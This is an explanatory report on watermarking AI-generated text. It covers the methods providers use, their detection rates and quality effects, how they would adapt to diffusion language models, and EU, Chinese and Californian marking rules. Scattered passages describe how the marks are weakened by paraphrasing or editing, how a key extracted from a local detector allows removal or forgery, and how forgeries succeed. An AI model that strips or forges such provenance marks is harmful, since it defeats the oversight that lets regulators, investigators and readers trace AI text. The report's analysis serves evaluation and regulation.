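In the first case, the shopping site notices that the accounts are new and post in bursts, and it groups their reviews. A watermark test on the pooled reviews gives a high score for one provider's key. The investigator now knows which company to ask, and the result may help justify a legal request for records. The provider then searches its log for the reviews and finds the account that generated them. Once the log has produced an exact match, the watermark matters less. If the account belongs to a business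 that built its own app on the model, the investigator has to ask that business which of its users sent the prompts.

In the second case, the investigator tests the same number of reviews against every available key and finds nothing. The reviews could have come from a downloaded model, a hosted model without a watermark, a paraphrasing tool or people paid to write them. A style-based detector might favour one explanation, but its error rate is unknown without tests on diffusion text. The best leads are network addresses, payment details, shared phone numbers and the sellers who benefit from the reviews, all of which would exist even if no AI were involved. If these lead to the spammer's computer, the prompts and drafts saved there would be far stronger evidence than any analysis of the published text.

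## Which text watermarks are in use, and would they run on a diffusion model?

Google and Anthropic watermark text from their main language models, and OpenAI began introducing a watermark in October 2026. The serving software vLLM lets anyone who runs an open model add one. All of these methods compute their keyed numbers from the tokens just before the current position, so none would run properly on a masked diffusion model generating in its usual order. A provider could compute the numbers from positions instead, but it would have to change the detector, and the watermark could then distort the text whenever the model draws a token more than once.

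### Who marks text, and who can check it

Anthropic marks all text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, including text accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It has also added the mark to older models, as far back as Opus 3. On six of these older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or the settings that limit which tokens the model can choose. The mark applies worldwide because Anthropic doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), users can't turn it off. The detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools, and for some companies that must check their own output.

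Until August, it was unclear whether Google watermarked text from the Gemini API. In the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a representative first said it didn't, then checked with colleagues and said it did. That answer also covers text from Google AI Studio and Antigravity. Outsiders can't test this text because the public detector described in Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* accepts only images, video and audio. A version for text is still in development.

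OpenAI chose a narrower launch. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks, and that API customers anywhere could turn the watermark on for selected models. Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

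SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, marks text from its API unless a customer's administrator opts out, according to SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking*.

### SynthID's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, and Claude's watermark is a version of it. The Next Web (2026) describes the method as a knockout bracket in which the key and the preceding words decide each round.

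Suppose a model has written "The" and gives the next word a 50% chance of being "ferry", 30% of being "boat" and 20% of being "ship". The software draws four candidates in these proportions and gets "ferry", "boat", "ferry" and "ship". The key and the preceding tokens assign each word a 0 or a 1 for each round:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ferry | 0 | 1 |
| boat | 1 | 0 |
| ship | 1 | 1 |

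In round 1, "boat" beats the first "ferry" and "ship" beats the second. In round 2, "ship" beats "boat", so the model writes "ship". The software breaks ties at random. When the detector recomputes the numbers for "ship", it finds two 1s. The numbers average about 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

The software can also calculate the effect of a round without drawing any candidates. If a word has probability p and number g, and S is the total probability of all words with a 1, the round changes p to

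p × (1 + g − S)

Here S is 0.5 in round 1, so the probability of "ship" rises from 20% to 30%. In round 2, S is 0.55 and the probability rises to 43.5%. Other keys would favour other words, and over all keys "ship" wins 20% of the time, which is the probability the model gave it. In practice the formula is needed because a bracket with 30 rounds would require about a billion candidates. Rialland and colleagues still consider tournament sampling hard to implement without slowing the model down, and chose the Gumbel rule for vLLM.

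If one word has a probability of 95%, all four candidates are the same 81% of the time, and the key can't affect the choice. This is why Claude's mark is sparse in code and factual passages. Anthropic hasn't given detection rates in either of its explanations of the watermark.

### OpenAI's textGrain

A model with a Gumbel watermark and a single key always gives the same answer to the same prompt. OpenAI's method, textGrain, keeps some ordinary randomness by limiting how much the key affects each choice.

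Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) explain how textGrain works in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. At each position, the software sorts the vocabulary into blocks, picks one of several columns, and gives each block-column pair a random score. The detector can recompute all of this from the key and the text. The software then looks for the joint distribution of blocks and columns with the highest expected score, while keeping each block's probability unchanged and all columns equally likely. It draws a block using the chosen column, then draws a token from that block in proportion to the model's probabilities. An entropy budget limits the share of the model's uncertainty that the key may resolve.

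Suppose there are two columns and two blocks, one containing "ferry" at 60% and the other "boat" at 40%. With a generous budget, the software might always write "ferry" in column 1 and write it 20% of the time in column 2. With a tight budget, it might write "ferry" 80% of the time in column 1 and 40% in column 2. Either way, "ferry" averages 60% across the two columns. Knowing the key removes about 63% of the uncertainty about which word is written in the first case and 13% in the second.

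In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection was much lower for mathematics. According to the title of Rijo's article, detection fell to 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. A drop this steep is typical of watermarks that hash several preceding tokens.

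Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain with a fixed number of columns is harder to detect than a Gumbel watermark when editors have removed most of the mark and the model's word choices were mostly predictable. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) of positions keeps the mark, and the model gives all tokens other than the most likely one a combined probability of n^(−q). In long texts, a Gumbel watermark is detectable if 2p + q is below 1, but textGrain is detectable only if 2p + 2q is below 1.

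If a text has 10,000 tokens and the most likely token has a probability of about 97.5% at every position, q is 0.4. Ignoring constants, a Gumbel watermark is then detectable if more than about 6% of positions keep their mark, while textGrain needs about 40%. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to the fixed number of columns rather than the entropy budget, and show that using more columns for longer texts recovers some of it.

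### Keyrings and TextOrca

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, handles the problem of identical answers differently, by keeping the Gumbel rule but changing the key from one request to the next. The provider holds several keyrings, each with its own set of keys, and secretly picks a keyring at random for each request. With 16 keyrings, two identical requests have a one-in-16 chance of using the same one.

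An optional setting makes answers more varied by mixing the keyed random values with fresh ones that are never stored. At a correlation of 0.95, the software adds 0.95 times the keyed value to about 0.31 times the fresh value. Two answers can then differ even if they share a keyring, but the watermark is slightly weaker.

The detector, TextOrca, weights the tokens' scores and adds them up. In unmarked text, each score of −ln(1 − r) follows an exponential distribution, so TextOrca can calculate how likely a total is to arise by chance without first testing unmarked samples. Using different keyrings still makes detection harder, because the detector has no record of which one was used. If it tested 16 keyrings separately, an overall false-positive rate of 0.1% would require a rate of about 0.006% for each.

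Mistral reports detecting 91% to 95% of marked texts at 256 tokens, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also reports better detection than SynthID-Text, textGrain and the watermark from *TextSeal2* (2026) at the same loss of variety. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or beat the other methods OpenAI tested, including SynthID-Text. Each company ran its own comparison, so neither ranking is independent.

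### Do these watermarks make the writing worse?

The providers say their watermarks don't reduce quality. Google DeepMind added SynthID-Text to part of Gemini's traffic, compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over about 20 million responses, and found no statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked responses side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic cites both results and says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Mistral found no significant difference on its benchmarks, which included tests of AI agents.

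*Watermarks Without Verification* reports that the most prominent objection after Anthropic's announcement was that a watermark would inevitably degrade code. Anthropic replies that the mark has no effect where only one token would work and mostly appears in arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments.

*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) disputes the claim that watermarks are harmless. The study gave models a document containing the facts they needed, then had them answer questions about it with and without a watermark on their answers. It counted the answers that went from right to wrong, minus those that went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell under all six methods tested, including a Gumbel watermark and one in the style of SynthID, and generally fell further as the watermark became easier to detect. With a green-list watermark, numbers and dates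 suffered most.

Ye and colleagues think a harmless change of wording can draw the model's attention away from the evidence. In one of their illustrations, the watermark leads the model to write "session" instead of "meeting", and the model then gives the date as May 21 instead of May 12. To test this explanation, they turned the watermark off whenever the next token was part of a fact. The model still paid less attention to the relevant passage, and the effect grew when the same question came later in the answer. Leaving factual tokens unmarked and strengthening attention to the evidence reduced the errors by about 90%, at a setting that detected 90% of marked texts with a 1% false-positive rate.

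The drop under the Gumbel rule is hard to explain. If a watermark leaves the distribution of whole answers unchanged, it should correct wrong answers as often as it spoils right ones. Either the distribution changed, which can happen when the same key is used for many similar prompts, or part of the drop comes from the design of the test.

Google's ratings don't establish whether watermarking makes answers less accurate, because a user who doesn't know the right date won't notice a wrong one. A provider could check by asking its production model the same factual questions under many watermark keys and comparing the error rate with that of unmarked answers.

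### Why speculative decoding is not a problem

Autoregressive models can also produce several tokens per pass without losing the context that a watermark needs. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry" and the draft continues "left before the rain". The large model calculates probabilities for each drafted position, given the words to the left of that position. It might accept "left", "before" and "the", but reject "rain" and write "storm". If it had rejected "before", it would also have discarded "the rain", because it had calculated the probabilities for those words with "before" in the context.

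Under the standard rule, the large model accepts a drafted token with a probability equal to its own probability for that token divided by the small model's, capped at 1. If the small model gave "rain" 50% and the large model gave it 20%, the large model would accept it 40% of the time. After a rejection, the large model draws a replacement from the tokens to which it gave a higher probability than the small model did. The finished text has exactly the large model's distribution.

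With a Gumbel watermark, the large model can instead use the key to choose its own token at each position and accept the draft tokens up to the first mismatch. Either way, the software finalizes tokens from left to right, so it can compute each hash from tokens that won't change.

A masked diffusion model has no such check, and it may keep a word before choosing the one to its left. But if a diffusion model only wrote the draft and an autoregressive model checked it, existing watermarks should work unchanged, since the autoregressive model would make every final choice.

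### Adapting the watermarks to diffusion

The assessments below are analysis unless they mention a test. SynthID-Text, textGrain, Keyrings and the vLLM watermark all need the preceding tokens. A provider could keep its detector and mark only the positions where those tokens are already in place, but with a four-token hash and random unmasking, the detector would need about 25 times as much text, as calculated earlier.

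Using the position instead of the preceding tokens would restore full coverage. The key and the position would then determine the 0s and 1s in each round of SynthID-Text, and the blocks, columns and scores in textGrain. Each detector could keep its scoring formula but would have to look up the numbers by position and try several alignments, as in Bagchi and colleagues' Gumbel watermark for LLaDA.

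One weakness of position keys is that every answer uses the same rows of numbers. Choosing a keyring at random for each request could help by varying the rows, but the detector would have to try more combinations. With 16 keyrings and five alignments, it would run 80 tests on every text.

A keyring wouldn't prevent the distortion that arises when the software discards an improbable token and draws again with the same numbers. In the earlier example, the model gives "ferry" 60% and "boat" 40%, keeps "ferry" if it comes up first and draws again if "boat" does. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

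| Watermark | How often "ferry" ends up in the text |
|---|---|
| none | 84% |
| textGrain, tight budget | 80% |
| tournament with four candidates | 79% |
| textGrain, generous budget | 68% |
| Gumbel | 60% |

The textGrain rows use the budgets from the two-column example above. When the key controls less, the result is closer to that of unmarked text, because the second draw can come out differently. A tournament with many rounds leaves little to chance, so its result would be close to the Gumbel watermark's 60%.

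If a model writes block by block, the software could also hash the last four tokens of the previous block together with each token's position in the current one. These inputs are known before the new block begins, and they differ from answer to answer. But the detector would need to find where each block starts, and changing any one of those four tokens would erase the mark from the whole next block.

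Of the tested watermarks, TIDEmark, the block watermark by Luxembourg and colleagues, is the most similar to textGrain because both use optimal transport to preserve the model's probabilities. Its results on LLaDA suggest that a diffusion version of textGrain could preserve quality in prose but might be hard to detect without extra distortion.

### Do commercial diffusion models carry a mark?

It is unclear whether any commercial diffusion language model has a text watermark. Google's confirmation covers the Gemini API and doesn't mention Gemini Diffusion. Google also offers SynthID-Text as open-source code that developers can add, with their own keys, to a model they run themselves. That method would probably work as it is on DiffusionGemma in its autoregressive mode, but in diffusion mode the method would need the changes described above.

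It is also unclear whether Inception watermarks Mercury's text. A company that builds a product on Mercury and wants to rely on Inception's watermark would have to ask Inception whether there is one and who can detect it. Developers on Google's forum asked the same questions about Gemini because they needed answers for their legal compliance files.

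## Do the laws on marking AI text fit diffusion models?

The wording of the laws fits diffusion models because none of it depends on the order in which a model writes. The European Union requires providers to mark AI text whatever kind of model produced it. China also requires labels on AI text, while California's law leaves text out. In the EU, however, nobody has set a numerical standard for how reliable a text mark must be, and a company that only releases a model for download has no duty to mark the model's output.

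### The duty in Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text. They must mark the output so that software can read the mark and people can find out that the content came from AI. The marking and detection methods must have four qualities, as far as this is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them roughly as follows:

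- Effective methods let people distinguish the system's output from other content.
- Reliable methods do this accurately under normal conditions, across everything the system produces.
- Robust methods still work after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable methods work across different providers' systems, whichever marking technique each provider uses.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

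The duty to mark AI text began on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amendment adopted that summer, added Article 111(4), which gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces the article. A diffusion service released in October therefore had to mark its text from launch, and older services must now do so too. Providers don't have to mark text generated before August.

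The duty also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure is the limit.

Article 50(2) exempts standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the user's material, and uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The guidelines count grammar correction and translation as exempt, but not summaries or paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning. The guidelines also exclude single words, captions, messages read only by machines, and source code, including comments that form part of it. Excluding code removes the hardest case for diffusion watermarks. Even Kim and colleagues' learned scheme detected only about a fifth of marked programs.

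### Can a provider blame the architecture?

A company with a diffusion model might argue that good watermarks for such models don't exist yet. The European Commission gives this argument some support. It defines a feasible solution as one that current technology can deliver "within the specific technical architecture" concerned. Providers need not use a solution that isn't yet developed or on the market, and the state of the art doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental, as nearly every published watermark for diffusion text is.

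On a plain reading of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, feasibility limits only how good the mark has to be. The duty to mark is in the preceding sentence, without that limit. Providers also have options that work today. A fixed green list runs on a diffusion model without modification, though it makes the writing worse, and some diffusion models can write from left to right.

The guidelines don't settle whether a company can defend itself by citing the limits of an architecture it chose for speed. They describe feasibility as objective and independent of any one provider's resources, so a regulator could reply that the company should have chosen a model it could mark. Those limits are therefore a better defense for a lower detection rate than for unmarked text.

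### What the code of practice requires for text

The EU's code of practice turns the four qualities into specific measures. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The Commission found it adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board endorsed that assessment the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

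Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them individually. The guidelines suggest that these companies compare their measures with the code's and explain the gaps.

On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Inception, which sells the Mercury diffusion models, wasn't on the list. Not signing doesn't itself break the law, but Inception would have to show compliance in another way if it is a provider under Article 50.

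The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires two marks, signed metadata and a watermark, for text in a file such as a PDF, Word document or HTML page. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, needs only the watermark, because plain characters can't carry metadata. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though the watermark may be less reliable than in very long texts.

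The guidelines are more flexible. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they let a provider rely on a single technique and give logging as an example. A company that hasn't signed the code could try to comply by logging its outputs, which works equally well for any kind of model. But it would have to persuade the authorities that this is enough, because the code's drafters consider logging insufficient on its own.

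Under the Article 50 guidelines, a provider also should not process information about the content's creator for marking or detection. Writing account numbers into text, as a scheme like CDMArk can, therefore goes beyond what Article 50 requires and seems to conflict with the guidelines. A model version number would be easier to justify, since the code already allows it in metadata.

### A left-to-right assumption in the evidence

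Neither Article 50(2) nor the code's section for providers assumes that a model writes from left to right. The guidelines define text as characters or numbers in a particular sequence, which describes the finished product. The code lets providers add the watermark while the model writes or afterwards. Marking afterwards could suit a diffusion model, since software could replace some words in the complete answer with synonyms chosen with a key. An autoregressive model could also rewrite the answer with an ordinary watermark, but that would lose much of the diffusion model's speed.

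The technical advice to the Commission was less neutral. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study completed in January 2026, reviewed techniques that had been tested on autoregressive models, yet it describes most of them as architecture-agnostic. This is wrong for watermarks that hash the preceding tokens, as Gloaguen and colleagues had shown four months earlier.

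Bontcheva and colleagues chose the 200-token limit because current techniques reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect to lower it as methods improve. They don't say what detection rate counts as basic. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a simple adaptation of the green list detected 50% to 71% of diffusion texts of about this length at a 1% false-positive rate. DMark, the scheme they designed for diffusion models, detected at least 92%. The limit is therefore realistic for diffusion models if the provider uses a watermark designed for them.

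The amount of text in a token also varies. Two models with different vocabularies may divide the same 150-word answer into 190 and 210 tokens, so only one of their providers has to mark it.

### Detectors that work across companies

A provider that marks its text but offers no way to detect the mark doesn't comply with Article 50(2). Under the code, the detector must be free, though providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. For free-form text, signatories may limit access to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because unreliable results could mislead the public. The limit is meant to be temporary.

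The European Commission would ideally like detectors that anyone can run on their own device, but this is hard to reconcile with a secret key. A green-list detector on someone's laptop would contain the key, and anyone who extracted it could edit a text until the mark disappeared or write a new text that passed the test. Christ and Gunn proposed embedding digital signatures in the text, which would allow public checking without revealing the signing key but would need much longer texts.

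By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. The code offers these routes, or another that achieves the same result:

- a standard interface that sends a text to the relevant providers' detectors
- a "signpost", which is a publicly readable mark in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs and others can join

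None of these routes requires providers to use the same watermark, so a company with a diffusion model can connect its own detector. Google is also extending its SynthID technology to other companies. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners.

Checking a text with many connected detectors makes a false accusation more likely, just as testing it against several providers' keys does. With 30 independent detectors, each would need a false-positive rate of about 0.03% to keep the combined rate at 1%. A signpost pointing to the right detector would avoid most of these tests, but it would use some of the limited room a short answer has for a watermark, and a forger could copy it.

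Changing keys regularly to resist forgery has a similar drawback, because under the code a replacement detector must still recognise older marked content. After two years of monthly changes, a provider would have to check text against 24 keys.

Forgery is hard to rule out even when a text has two kinds of mark. Puccetti warns that someone can remove the signed metadata and edit the words but leave the watermark in place, so that the provider appears responsible for the altered text. Signatories have to test whether their methods can reveal such tampering. A detector that only counts green tokens can't reveal it, because inserting "not" into a 300-token answer can reverse its meaning while barely changing the score.

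### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, explicitly cover text. Chat and writing services must add a visible notice to the text or the interface around it, and a hidden label to file metadata. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them, so a provider can comply without changing how a diffusion model chooses its words.

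California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It requires hidden disclosures and a free detection tool for images, video and audio, but not for text. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and makers of recording devices that take effect later. The amendment did not extend the marking requirement to text.

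| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the marking duty cover plain text? | yes | yes | no |
| Must the words themselves carry a watermark? | yes under the code, above 200 tokens | no, only encouraged | no |
| Must AI text have a visible label? | only some published text | yes, for chat and writing services | no |

The visible label in the EU comes from a separate duty in Article 50(4). Organisations that publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

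There is a reasonable case for California's approach. A text watermark is easier to lose than an image watermark, and a false positive can harm a student or journalist who wrote every word. People who want to deceive can paraphrase the text or use an unmarked model, so the burden falls mainly on those who comply. Even *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) introduces Meta's decision by citing the growing realism of AI media, a concern that applies mainly to images and video. OpenAI has acknowledged the limits of text watermarking.

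On the other hand, exempting text would give up the cases where watermarks work well, such as long answers that people copy with few changes. As a compromise, the code requires the mark but restricts who can test for it. This reduces the risk of casual accusations but prevents most readers from checking a text themselves.

### Who has to mark

A company that runs a chat service on its own diffusion model is the provider and has to mark the text. To show compliance, it would need a working detector, test results for text generated with its real settings, and records of how it meets each measure. If the model counts as general-purpose, the EU's AI Office would supervise the company, because the same company provides both the model and the service.

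It is less clear who must mark the text if the company sells only API access to the model. Article 50 covers AI systems, which may include a model, but it doesn't explicitly cover general-purpose models on their own. The guidelines treat a company as the provider of a system if customers can use the product without modifying it or adding components. A customer who has to build an application around the model may therefore be the one who must mark the text.

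Someone who only releases model weights, like those of LLaDA, has no duty under Article 50. The guidelines and the code only encourage model developers to build in a mark. An earlier draft of the code had already reduced the expectations on developers, according to the Agence Europe headline *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. In its comments on that draft, WITNESS asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models.

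An open-source licence doesn't exempt a complete application. A developer who combines LLaDA with an interface and offers it as a writing tool must ensure that the tool's text is marked. The weights may already contain a watermark, but the code's robustness tests cover only changes to the text, not changes to the model. A watermark could therefore pass the tests and still disappear when someone fine-tunes the weights.

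Companies that build on someone else's model may be the least prepared. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* predicts that the duty to mark AI text will surprise companies that never trained a model but sell a branded writing tool or an automated workflow. They can rely on the model provider's watermark and test results, but they remain responsible for their own product's output.

A travel site might sell a trip planner built on a hosted diffusion model. If the model's provider watermarks the text, the site needs to know who can use the detector. It should also test whether the watermark is still detectable in its finished pages, because it may shorten answers or combine them with other text. If the provider doesn't watermark the text, the site can't add a watermark during sampling, because the sampling software runs on the provider's servers. It would have to mark the text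 afterwards or choose another model.

### A test for any kind of model

Signatories to the code must measure error rates on texts of varying length and subject, and again after changes such as word substitution, paraphrasing and translation. But the code sets neither a maximum false-positive rate nor a minimum detection rate. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that providers will rely on their own tests until common benchmarks exist. Garina also expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret the rules in practice.

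A common test could judge the finished text regardless of how the model wrote it. If regulators required detection of 90% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's textGrain would fail on psychology texts, where its published detection rate is about 80%. DMark would pass on LLaDA. But DMark changes the model's word probabilities, while textGrain is designed to preserve them, so a fair test would also have to limit the loss of quality.

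Showing that a detector's false-positive rate is low takes a large sample. If the detector flags none of n unmarked texts, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 texts with no false flags. The sample should include both human writing and unmarked text from other AI systems, since the false-positive rate may differ between them.

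Regulators would have to fix the length in words or characters, because tokens vary between models. They would also have to count every answer above the minimum length, including repetitive ones, and require results for the settings that customers get. For a diffusion model, these include the unmasking order, the block size and the number of tokens per pass, all of which can change the detection rate. A provider of an autoregressive model would likewise report its temperature and other sampling settings.

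The edits used to test watermarks could determine which ones pass. A rule that required 90% detection after a full paraphrase would have excluded all five schemes in *DenMark*'s comparison, including DenMark itself. Replacing 10% of the words would be a much easier test, but passing it would show little about whether a watermark can be detected after another model rewrites the text.

Resistance to forgery needs its own test, because a watermark can survive editing and still be easy to copy. The result depends on how many marked texts the forger has seen. Forgeries of TANGO succeeded far more often with 200 texts to learn from than with 25, so regulators would also have to fix that number to make providers' results comparable.
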